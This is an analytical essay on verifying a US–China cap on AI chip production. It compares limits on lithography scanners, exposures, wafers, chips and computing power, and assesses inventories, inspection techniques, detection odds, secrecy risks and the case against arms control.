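The low and high cases also show how much room each kind of cap leaves. Suppose a state starts in the low case, agrees to a cap at its current level, and then improves to the high case.

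| What the cap limits | Growth in working chips without a breach | What could cause the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 6.8 times | Faster or upgraded machines, longer running time, fewer exposures per wafer, better yield |
| Exposures | 3.8 times | Fewer exposures per wafer, better yield |
| Wafers | 3 times | Better yield |
| Finished chips | None | The number is fixed, but each chip can be faster |
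| Total computing power | None | The total is fixed, but memory and software can improve |

**Scanners.** A count of scanners does not show how fast they are or how their owners have modified them. According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML shipped its machines to China legally and Chinese factories then upgraded them. Some upgrades involve only software. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted licences for software that could unlock settings useful for multi-patterning. An inspector could not detect such an update by counting machines.

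The parties could instead give each scanner a weight. If a machine that prints 275 wafers an hour counts as 1, one that prints 330 counts as 1.2. The parties to the Iran deal similarly agreed to convert different centrifuge models into separative work units. The weight would have to reflect more than speed, because an EUV machine can print in one exposure what an immersion scanner prints in two to four. The institute wants export rules to define scanners by measurable properties such as wavelength, aperture and overlay accuracy (how precisely each layer lines up with the one below). It proposed this list to keep machines out of China, but a treaty's counting rule could use the same properties.

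Under a limit on exposures, a faster scanner brings no advantage, because it only uses up the allowance sooner. But the limit would be hard to set fairly. Suppose each country may make 100 million exposures a year. A country with EUV machines that needs 80 exposures per wafer can finish 1.25 million wafers. A country that has to expose each of the twelve difficult layers four times instead of once needs 116 exposures per wafer and can finish only 862,000. China would hardly accept the same limit as the United States. A higher limit for China would become generous if Chinese engineers later reduced the number of exposures they needed.

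**Wafers.** A limit on wafers removes this disadvantage, but it doesn't account for which chips are printed on them or how many of those chips work. A factory that raised its yield from 20 to 60 per cent would triple its output of working chips from the same number of wafers. The same production lines can make chips for phones or for AI. A limit on all wafers would restrict carmakers as well. To limit only AI wafers, inspectors would need a way to identify them, but chip designs are closely guarded secrets.

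**Finished chips.** If the cap counts only working chips, a state can't get around it by improving its yield. But the parties would have to define an AI chip, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that no bright line separates AI chips from others. For now, inspectors could recognise them by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The parties would also have to decide whether a package containing several dies counts as one chip or several. Even if they settled both questions, a company could stay within the cap while replacing each permitted chip with one twice as fast.

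**Total computing power.** The same draft treaty offers a unit that would prevent this. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents a year, a state could make a million such chips or half a million chips twice as fast.

Rated speed is still an imperfect measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips often wait for data from memory, and that large training runs depend on how quickly chips can exchange data. A state could improve both and get more useful work from the same rated total. Software also improves. The draft treaty relies on a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years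 at that pace, a fixed amount of computing power would do work that once needed nine times as much.

All of this is substitution, as when the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on a fixed number of launchers under SALT I. A unit closer to computing power allows less substitution but requires counting millions of small items instead of a few hundred large ones. A cap on weighted scanners is probably the most practical choice, if the parties set it well below the present fleet and revise it as yields improve. It would limit what a country could make rather than what it does make, so a country that used its scanners mainly to make chips for cars and phones could fairly complain.

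### What a 1 per cent error could hide

Suppose the parties choose to count wafers and allow each country one million 7 nm-class wafers a year. On the assumptions above, producing that many would take 35 to 80 scanners. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 10,000 wafers. With 90 dies on each and a yield of 20 to 60 per cent, those wafers would contain 180,000 to 540,000 working chips, compared with Huawei's target of 1.6 million for all of 2026.

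If each chip were half as fast as an H100 (another assumption), even the smaller number would come to 90,000 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites and other methods can mostly detect data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents when nobody is hiding them. If the owner is hiding them, outsiders cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. With a 1 per cent error, a determined state could therefore get enough chips to fill a data centre that it might manage to conceal.

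Inspectors could miss an excess of 1 per cent, and could notice a smaller one. The test used for missing uranium applies here too. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 10,000 wafers, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of 20 for a country producing exactly its limit of 1 million, they should query any measured total above 1,016,450.

| Wafers above the cap | Working chips they contain | Chance of a query |
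|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 180,000 to 540,000 | 26% |
| 20,000 | 360,000 to 1.1 million | 64% |
| 33,000 | 590,000 to 1.8 million | 95% |

Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an excess over the cap only if it reached about 33,000 wafers. At good yields, that many wafers would contain more chips than Huawei planned to make in a year.

An error of 1 per cent may also be optimistic. Wafers are separate items, so a complete count would in principle be exact. But factories scrap some wafers halfway through and use others for tests, and inspectors would have to rely on the owner to say which. To estimate the number of wafers from the number of exposures, they would have to know whether each wafer took 92 exposures or 116. If they assumed the midpoint, their estimate could be wrong by more than 11 per cent.

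As with a fuel plant's scales, a constant bias is worse than a random error. Independent monthly errors of 1 per cent partly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.3 per cent over a year, but a count that is always 1 per cent too low would miss 50,000 wafers over five years, or between 900,000 and 2.7 million chips. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, which limits how large a hidden stock could become.

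Counting scanners avoids this problem, but missing a single scanner would leave more production uncounted than the 1 per cent error on wafers. One scanner can finish 12,500 to 28,300 wafers a year.

### The initial inventory

Any cap on scanners would have to start with an accurate count of existing machines, and public figures are only rough. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 90 of these immersion scanners went to China, because Chinese customers accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion sales that year. The number could be somewhat different if that share refers to revenue rather than machines. The institute gives the size of the whole Chinese fleet only as "several hundred".

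Later figures are no more precise, because most are shares of revenue. China provided about 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). In the first half of 2026 the share was roughly 16 per cent, as reported in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). These percentages cannot show how many machines China received. ASML also delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, none of which could lawfully go to China, and their high prices make them a large part of total revenue.

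Second-hand machines add to the uncertainty. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that ASML sold 66 new machines and six refurbished ones in the third quarter of 2025. An inventory that only added up sales could count a resold scanner twice or still list it in its first owner's country.

ASML could do much better with its own delivery records, which should show each machine's serial number and customer. Its service records would be more useful still, because they show where an engineer last saw a scanner and whether it was working, rather than just where it was shipped years ago. The company earned €2.762 billion from maintenance and upgrades in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 per cent of its revenue, according to TrendForce. Takshashila's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) notes that chipmaking machines deteriorate quickly without constant maintenance.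 A scanner that ASML had not serviced for two years would therefore probably be idle or in pieces, unless someone else was maintaining it.

American policy could cut off this source. The MATCH Act is still a bill, but in August TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch report that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands for a near-total ban.

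The American Enterprise Institute also wants ASML to stop servicing scanners that can make advanced chips, so that China's fleet wears out. That might well reduce the number of working machines. But Chinese engineers would try to keep them running, moving parts between them and perhaps moving whole machines, and outsiders would no longer have an independent record of these changes. The IAEA had the same difficulty with Iran's centrifuges after 2021. A government that expected to negotiate a cap in a few years would therefore have a reason to let the servicing continue.

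For the American side of the inventory, the two countries would have to agree on whose scanners count as American. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, mostly for American designers and mostly in Taiwan. A cap on scanners in the United States and China would leave out TSMC's scanners in Taiwan. China would object that the United States' main chip supplier was exempt, but the United States could not simply declare factories in Taiwan as its own.

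*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a way round this. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could accept inspections of its chip factories on similar terms. Beijing claims Taiwan, so even the wording would be hard to agree on.

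### Scanners that ASML never sold

ASML's records could not cover machines made in China, whose number has begun to grow. Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company, has started producing immersion scanners, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on an unnamed source. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC. By the end of July it had delivered its first five, and factories were testing them for 28 nm chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

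This is a small number next to the roughly 130 immersion scanners that ASML makes in a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The machines are also inferior, and analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that making a handful of scanners is very different from making ones that can run reliably through thousands of wafers. But 20 machines a year would matter under a tight cap. If a country already had the 80 scanners it was allowed, one year's unrecorded production would put it a quarter over the limit, or less if the treaty counted each slower machine as less than one scanner.

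Aishengna would also make an inventory difficult. It has no website and has published nothing about its operations. It has absorbed teams from two other Chinese lithography companies and shares an address with one of them, Yuliangsheng.

Yuliangsheng's scanner shows that even the boundary between a Chinese machine and a European one is unclear. The Financial Times reported that SMIC is testing the scanner and Huawei is trying it on its own production lines. The machine uses projection lenses made by the German company Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and it is unclear how the lenses got there. If they came out of an ASML scanner, somebody has taken apart a machine that ASML's records still show as complete. If they came from somewhere else, there may be more lenses like them. In either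 case, it might be better to count lenses than machines, for the same reason that Fetter and Garwin preferred to tag a tank's turret instead of its fender.

China's EUV programme is much less advanced. The prototype Reuters reported in December 2025 had made no chips by August 2026, as James notes. By October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, had confirmed that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) ("Huawei confirms the development of Chinese EUV lithography").

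That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, also presented a prototype EUV light source. The company says that 90 per cent of the prototype's parts are Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. A light source is only one part of a scanner, and 15 watts is far too little for a commercial factory. Experts quoted by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. ASML took 13 years to get from a working prototype to a product.

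One of those experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may be publicising prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Another suggests that state-funded researchers need to show results. Both motives encourage exaggeration. Under a cap, a country that wanted more scanners than it was allowed would instead want its rivals to think its industry was failing. Today's announcements are therefore a poor guide to how open Chinese companies would be once each machine counted against a limit.

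### The two published proposals for a production cap

None of these sources proposes a treaty limit on lithography scanners. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that two include caps on chip production and three others, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, include inspections of chip factories. Six of the eight would track chip production in some way. The comparison does not examine how the United States and China would check each other, which is the main problem for a cap between rivals.

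*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains one of the two caps. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to prevent a breakout by a country that builds up capacity and then withdraws, but they should leave room to replace old chips and to expand modestly for approved uses.

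The draft gives no number and does not divide the total between countries. The council decides by consensus, so either government could block a cap or refuse to tighten one. This would protect each side from an unfair limit, but it might mean that no limit was ever set.

The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster or more efficient designs, which addresses some of the growth that a limit on the number of chips would miss. If the restrictions worked, the permitted chips would stay roughly as powerful as they were when the parties set the limit. But the parties would also have to promise to limit what their engineers study, which is harder to check than the number of chips leaving a factory. The draft also halts AI chip production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor, and mentions a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring is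 infeasible. Both measures would bring back the zero baseline, since any AI chip from a halted factory would be a breach.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the other cap, as part of a system for pausing the development of dangerous AI. Governments would agree on what counts as a high-performance AI chip, set national quotas and license manufacturers to produce up to them. Each manufacturer would enter every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and national regulators, with help from international inspectors, would compare the ledger with the factory's output and shipping data. Penalties for exceeding a quota would include losing the licence or access to lithography machines. (*How to Catch a GPU* does not list factory inspections for this proposal, but the text describes them.)

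The proposed quotas draw on two existing systems. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production limits for controlled drugs, based on estimated legitimate need. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, co-ordinates its members' output. The drug quotas apply within one country, whose government can enter factories and prosecute their owners. OPEC is closer to an agreement between sovereign states, but its members limit production largely for their own profit, and producing extra oil does not threaten anyone's security.

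The proposal also has two gaps as a model for a US–China cap. Its examples of places that would receive quotas are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. The suggested list for its register of critical chipmaking equipment includes EUV machines but not the immersion scanners on which China's advanced chips depend.

Both proposals would count finished AI chips, but neither converts that number into wafers, exposures or scanners. Negotiators would need such a conversion to check a declared chip total against what the factories could have made. With the figures available in 2026, one scanner might account for 224,000 chips a year or for more than a million, so the check would expose a false total only if it was very far off.

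## Which safeguards techniques would work on a capped lithography fleet

Suppose the United States and China each agree to run no more than 100 immersion scanners, all in declared fabs (chip factories), and to finish no more than a million advanced wafers a year. These limits are illustrative. Baker, writing about AI chips, distinguishes three ways a state could make more than it admits. It could under-report what its declared machines produce, hide extra machines in a declared fab, or run an undeclared fab.

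Inspectors can detect an extra scanner in a declared fab by checking each scanner they find against a list. Extra wafers from a lawful scanner look exactly like lawful ones, so inspectors must show that particular wafers are unlisted or that the total is too high. No scanners are permitted in an undeclared fab, so finding even one there proves a breach.

| Technique | What inspectors compare | Sign of a breach | Does it work under a cap? |
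|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner register and tags | Machines they find, with the register | An unlisted machine | Yes |
| Design verification | The building, with its declared plan | A scanner where the plan shows none | Yes |
| Seals and cameras | Idle machines, with the last inspection | A sealed machine in use | Yes |
| Supplier and service records | Deliveries and repairs, with the register | Work on an unlisted machine | Yes, while suppliers co-operate |
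| Short-notice visits | Wafers on the line, with the fab's records | Unlisted wafers | Yes, if the fab lists every wafer |
| Factory portals | Shipments, with declarations | An undeclared scanner or load of chips | Yes for scanners, poorly for chips |
| Wafer accounts and scanner logs | Recorded production, with declared output and the limit | A gap too large for normal variation | Only with a threshold |
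| Chip numbers | Chips in use, with production records | More unlisted chips than errors explain | Only with a threshold |
| Satellite images and trace sampling | Outside signs of activity, with declarations | A fab where none should exist | Hardly, at declared fabs |
| Informants | What staff know, with declarations | A credible report of hidden production | Less well at declared fabs |

### Checking the machines

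A register would list every scanner's serial number, model and location. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* drafts similar rules for clusters of AI chips, and they would be easier to follow for a few hundred scanners. Each country would have 120 days to find and list its machines. It would then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a machine, so that inspectors could watch the move.

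With only 100 machines on each side, inspectors could check all of them instead of a sample. If the agreement banned unlisted scanners, finding one would prove a breach, however many scanners the country had. If a listed scanner was missing, the country would still be within its limit, but the machine might be printing wafers somewhere else. The country should therefore have to show it to inspectors or prove that it no longer exists.

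An owner might also put the same serial number on two machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that basic serial numbers on chips would not withstand a determined adversary, and a metal plate on a scanner is no harder to copy. Copying matters less for scanners than for tanks, because moving a scanner means dismantling it and setting it up again in another clean room. Inspectors who visited every declared fab within a few days would see the same number twice. They could spread their visits over the year if the tags were impossible to copy. The tag should go on the projection lens, which is harder to replace than the casing, though inspectors might have to wait for maintenance to read it.

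The draft agreement treats a broken or surplus AI chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. Scanners need the same rule. Otherwise a country could write off ten machines as broken, buy ten replacements and then repair the originals. As an alternative, Baker suggests storing chips until they are obsolete, but that would not work for scanners, which stay useful much longer.

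Seals and cameras suit machines that a country may keep but not use. If the cap were 100 scanners and a country had 130 when the agreement began, it might seal the extra 30, as Iran did with its surplus centrifuges, instead of destroying them. A sealed scanner would not be allowed to print anything, so inspectors would only have to check that the seal was intact and that nobody had used the machine. A broken seal would not prove production, but the country would have to explain it. A camera pointed at an idle machine would also record few trade secrets, unlike one on a working production line. The drawback is the risk of breakout, since the country could break all 30 seals and raise its capacity by 30 per cent, and the other side would know about it but could not prevent it. START I reduced a similar risk by limiting the number of mobile missiles in storage.

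For design verification, inspectors would compare the building with the plan its owner had declared. They would look for hidden rooms and for places that could hold another scanner, such as a base built to absorb vibration. Fabs often leave room to expand, so an empty base would not be a breach, but inspectors would know to check it on their next visit. Fabs also change their layouts, so owners would have to report alterations in advance. Under a cap on capacity, inspectors would need to estimate the most the fab could make, and the plan would help them do so.

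Service records offer evidence from outside the country under inspection. If an ASML engineer repaired a scanner whose serial number was not on the register, the record would be strong evidence of a breach. Orders for parts are weaker evidence, because a country with 100 scanners that bought enough parts for 110 might be stocking up. The parties would have to agree in advance how much was too much. Baker would also monitor what fabs buy, including materials, and might put cameras at the most centralised suppliers. These checks depend on the suppliers' co-operation, and on Washington letting ASML keep servicing Chinese machines. Chinese suppliers answer to Beijing, so inspectors would have to check their records as carefully as the fabs' own.

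Portal monitoring would work best at the factories that make scanners. Few machines leave such a factory each year, so inspectors could record each one's serial number at the gate, as the Americans did with missiles at Votkinsk, and add it to the register. Shipping a scanner without registering it would itself breach the agreement. ASML's factory is in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government would have to agree to the inspections.

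### Checking what the machines make

A limit on output requires accounts. Imagine a fab that receives 100,000 blank wafers in a year. It ships 88,000 finished wafers, scraps 7,000 and uses 4,000 for tests, while the number on the production line rises by 1,000. The account balances:

88,000 + 7,000 + 4,000 + 1,000 = 100,000

Wafers are separate items, so an honest fab should be able to account for them almost exactly. A dishonest owner could record good wafers as scrap and sell them. Inspectors could prevent that by making the fab keep its scrap until they had counted it, much as some enrichment plants hold cylinders for inspection. But the owner could also bring in 5,000 undeclared blanks and ship 5,000 undeclared finished wafers. The fab's account would omit both and still balance, as would the books of an enrichment plant that used undeclared uranium.

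Scanner logs would help detect undeclared wafers, because those wafers need exposures too. Baker proposes monitoring production with instruments on chipmaking machines or their power systems. At 100 exposures each, the 88,000 declared wafers need 8.8 million exposures, leaving aside scrap and tests. Another 5,000 wafers would add 500,000 exposures, or 5.7 per cent.

The owner could say the extra exposures were rework. Fabs strip and reprint a layer when the pattern is badly aligned, so some excess is normal. Suppose rework at honest fabs averages 4 per cent of declared exposures, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points from year to year. If inspectors accept one false alarm per fab every 20 years, they should query any excess above about 6.5 per cent.

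| Undeclared wafers | Working chips they contain | Chance of a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18,000 to 54,000 | 19% |
| 5,000 | 90,000 to 270,000 | 98% |

Inspectors also need to know whether anyone has altered the log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that devices for monitoring AI hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA safeguards do, rather than make it impossible. That seems the right standard for scanner logs too. A gap in the record would prompt inspectors to visit and count wafers by hand, although a patient cheater could blame a few gaps on faults.

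Inspectors could compare further totals from later stages of production. A commentary on monitoring chip production, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests also watching high-bandwidth memory, packaging, testing and server assembly. If a country declared a million AI chips but its packaging plants had used enough memory for 1.2 million, inspectors could ask where the rest had gone.

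A portal at a chip fab could stop undeclared scanners from entering, but it would be much less effective at stopping undeclared chips from leaving. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers and fits in the boot of a car. At 90 dies per wafer and a yield of 20 to 60 per cent, that is 450 to 1,350 working chips. A fab could smuggle out 10,000 wafers a year by getting about eight carriers a week past the gate. The inspectors at Magna could ignore nearly every vehicle because it was too small to hide a missile. At a chip fab, inspectors would have to search every vehicle and perhaps people's bags. They would also have to count wafers inside a clean room, since opening a carrier elsewhere could ruin the wafers.

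Random visits could work better at fabs than at enrichment plants, because chips take longer to make. A large enrichment plant can make a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium within days, whereas an advanced wafer typically spends two or three months in a fab. If an undeclared batch spent 60 days on the line, at least one of 12 random visits that year would fall within those 60 days about 88 per cent of the time.

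Inspectors would still have to recognise the undeclared wafers. The fab could enter each carrier in a tamper-resistant record, like the "mailbox" used for uranium cylinders, before its wafers reached the first scanner. Inspectors would then pick carriers at random and check them against the record. If 5 per cent of the carriers were unlisted, checking 50 would find at least one about 92 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent were unlisted all year, the chance would be about 40 per cent on each visit but more than 99 per cent over 12 visits. An unlisted carrier would itself be a violation of the listing rule, so inspectors would not have to establish the fab's total output.

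These figures hold only if the owner cannot hide the carriers before inspectors reach the production line. The owner could also give an unlisted carrier the number of a listed one, so the wafers would need marks that are hard to copy.

Finished chips may already have suitable marks. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes an industry-standard number that manufacturers burn into fuses on each chip. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector in a data centre can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Changing it to a chosen value would require rebuilding part of the circuit.

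The post proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, which would expose any later change without revealing the numbers. If inspectors found a chip that was not in the records, they would know that someone had left it out. But the fingerprint would not show whether the records were accurate when the manufacturer made them. The post calls a false original record "somewhat contrived", which is fair for a Taiwanese company that has no treaty limit to evade. Under a cap, a fab whose government wanted extra chips would have a strong reason to leave some out from the start, so inspectors would have to compare the records with wafer accounts and scanner logs.

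The number of chips also makes it impractical to treat every unlisted chip as a breach. If a country made 1.6 million chips and its clerks made one mistake in every 100,000 entries, 16 lawful chips would look illegal. The parties would have to agree on how many mismatches were too many.

### What lawful production hides

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down. This should work, because a closed fab has little traffic and needs little power. But a fab that makes 5 per cent more than its limit looks the same in satellite images as one that complies, and its electricity use may hardly change, since much of the power keeps the clean room running whatever the output. Even a ban on new AI chips would not solve this because, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out, someone would still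 have to check that the fabs were making only other kinds of chips.

Chip production also releases chemicals, and experts who took part in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) mention a sulphur fluoride gas and other persistent substances. One highly enriched particle can reveal a banned activity at an enrichment plant, but a fab's emissions do not show whether a wafer was within the limit, because lawful and unlawful wafers go through the same processes. Better filters could also hide a small rise in output by cutting emissions more than the extra production added to them.

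Trace detection has exposed secret industrial production at least once. CFC-11 is an ozone-depleting chemical once used in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production fell to near zero. Old foam and cooling equipment continued to leak CFC-11, so scientists expected emissions to decline gradually.

*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China had risen. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, measurements in South Korea and Japan showed an increase of 7,000 tonnes a year after 2012. New production was the likely cause.

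Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that emissions from China explained only about 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions, so roughly 4,700 to 10,500 tonnes a year must have come from elsewhere. The monitoring network did not cover other parts of Asia, Africa or South America. The measurements also could not show which industry or factory was responsible. Investigators on the ground had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants.

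The scientists' task resembled verifying a cap, since they had to detect emissions above the lawful leaks from old products. But the limit on new production was zero, so evidence of new production was also evidence of a breach. If the protocol had let China make 50,000 tonnes a year, a rise of 7,000 tonnes in emissions would not have shown that China had exceeded its limit, and someone would have had to audit the factories to find out.

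Detection was slow, too. Emissions rose after 2012, but scientists did not report the global increase until 2018, and Rigby and colleagues traced part of it to eastern China a year later. A similar delay could outlast the useful life of an AI chip.

Informants may notice violations that instruments miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among six layers of checks on AI computing, and treats satellite images as only a supplement. These three methods need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

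If a country breaks a cap, very few people may know. Most staff in a declared fab would see ordinary wafers and machines, and only those who kept the accounts would know that the total was false. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If ten managers falsify a declared fab's accounts, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 10 per cent. If 500 people build and run a secret fab, the chance is over 99 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, since a government would choose loyal people and punish informers, but a secret fab would still be much harder to hide than false accounts.

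### When the fab itself is secret

The agreement would ban immersion scanners from undeclared fabs, so any found there would be a violation, as under a full ban. Satellite images and informants would be more useful at these sites, because they would only have to show inspectors which building to visit.

*How to Catch a GPU* judges that secret fabs cannot make the most advanced AI chips today, because fabs capable of making them are too large and complex to build covertly. It expects this to remain true for some years. If dangerous AI came to need less computing power, smaller and simpler fabs might be enough, and the paper suggests compensating by tracking chipmaking equipment, which a scanner register would do.

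Disguising a fab might be easier than hiding one. Its owner could say openly that it made simple chips on older scanners, which the agreement would not cover, and then install an immersion scanner inside. Satellites would show an ordinary fab, so inspectors would need the right to enter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for challenge inspections at suspected sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Delays in letting inspectors in would perhaps matter less than they did at centrifuge workshops in Iran, because removing a scanner would probably leave behind a base and pipework that were hard to explain.

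Inspectors also have to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and the IAEA's ordinary procedures did not start the investigation in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given inspectors exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Washington and Beijing would probably also depend on their own intelligence agencies, and each might hesitate to request an inspection that revealed how it knew about a site.

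The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft agreement, has answered the objection that countries would run secret AI projects. It would look for them using a combination of supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart would also track the hundreds or thousands of experts capable of advanced AI or chip work, to check that none had joined a secret project. This is a good answer for secret fabs, which need machines, power, a building and experienced engineers all at once. It is less convincing for a declared fab that makes slightly too much, because such a fab has all of these lawfully.

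### How ready is fab inspection?

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "High", their top rating, and estimate that these measures would take less than a year to set up. The rating means they know of no major technological obstacle, and it assumes that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings.

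The rating is reasonable for inspectors and cameras, which already exist. The timetable looks too short for anything more complicated, since installing the monitoring equipment at Votkinsk and Magna took more than a year even after the two governments had signed a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) similarly says that data centre inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology, but adds that physical access would require a tighter and more detailed agreement.

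*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is also optimistic, even though it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, such as that AI methods will improve quickly and that governments will use AI for secret work. It finds that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement today. They could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious effort would make this possible. Most of the analysis concerns what chips do after they leave the fab, so it offers only indirect support for counting them at the fab.

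*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) looks at fabs directly and is more cautious, even though Harack co-wrote it. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defence. However, it is mainly concerned with whether someone has tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Counting chips is easier than checking each one for hidden changes.

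Baker also relies on layers of checks. He tentatively describes the combination as highly reliable, with at least five layers against any serious attempt to hide many AI chips. In his cost estimates, a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips used for a year. One scanner, at the low estimate of 224,000 working chips a year, could make that many in 16 days to five and a half months. Missing a single scanner for half a year could therefore mean missing a violation.

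Combining checks also helps less if they share a weakness. Three independent checks that each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation have an 88 per cent chance together. But a scanner missing from the register would probably have no log, tag or seal either, so all three checks could fail together. Service records, satellite images and informants are valuable partly because they do not depend on the register.

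### The secrets that inspectors would learn

Daley warns that the access a government needs for reassurance can also expose its rival's secrets. He cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of biotechnology with missile silos, which are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian industry. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. A lithography scanner is easy to recognise, like a silo, but it sits inside a commercial factory.

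Scanner logs could reveal a lot about Chinese chipmaking. An analyst could tell from the number of exposures per wafer how far Chinese engineers had reduced their reliance on multi-patterning, and the scrap count would help in estimating yield. The American officials who write export controls would value both figures. Daley adds that a government has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data with future analytical tools.

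His partial remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the compliance result from all other information, and that the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Inspectors might, for instance, learn from a scanner log only whether a month's exposures were within the allowance. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful and argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without making states or companies expose their secrets. Daley notes that researchers have demonstrated a way to limit disclosure in six narrow tasks, but not across a whole system that a hostile state is trying to exploit. A filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

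This objection is more serious if the agreement limits wafers or exposures than if it limits scanners. Inspectors can count scanners, read tags and check seals without learning much about how a fab uses its machines, but checking limits on wafers or exposures requires data about production itself. This is a good reason to cap scanners, even though the number of scanners is a poor guide to how many chips a country makes.

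### The case against any cap

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control entirely. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The same AI model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory".

This is a strong argument against using counts to verify how people use AI, but it is much weaker against a limit on scanners, which are large machines with serial numbers. Dodge and Hochberg list lithography tools among the industrial chokepoints that could hold back a rival, and export controls also depend on knowing who has the machines. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that current controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men over a scheme that allegedly misstated the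 destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A scanner would be much harder to smuggle than a server.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while American law holds US companies to the agreement. That expectation alone is no reason to skip inspections, since governments inspect each other because they fear cheating. But the legal difference would matter for informants. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation would take a much greater risk than an American one, who could turn to a court or a newspaper. Informants would therefore probably reveal more about American fabs than about Chinese ones, and Washington would have to rely more on registers, tags and portals.

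The two authors want the United States to keep its lead, so they would rather deny China the technology than agree on any mutual limit. No inspection system can overcome that objection, because a government that is ahead and expects to stay there has little reason to accept a cap, even if it were certain its rival would comply.
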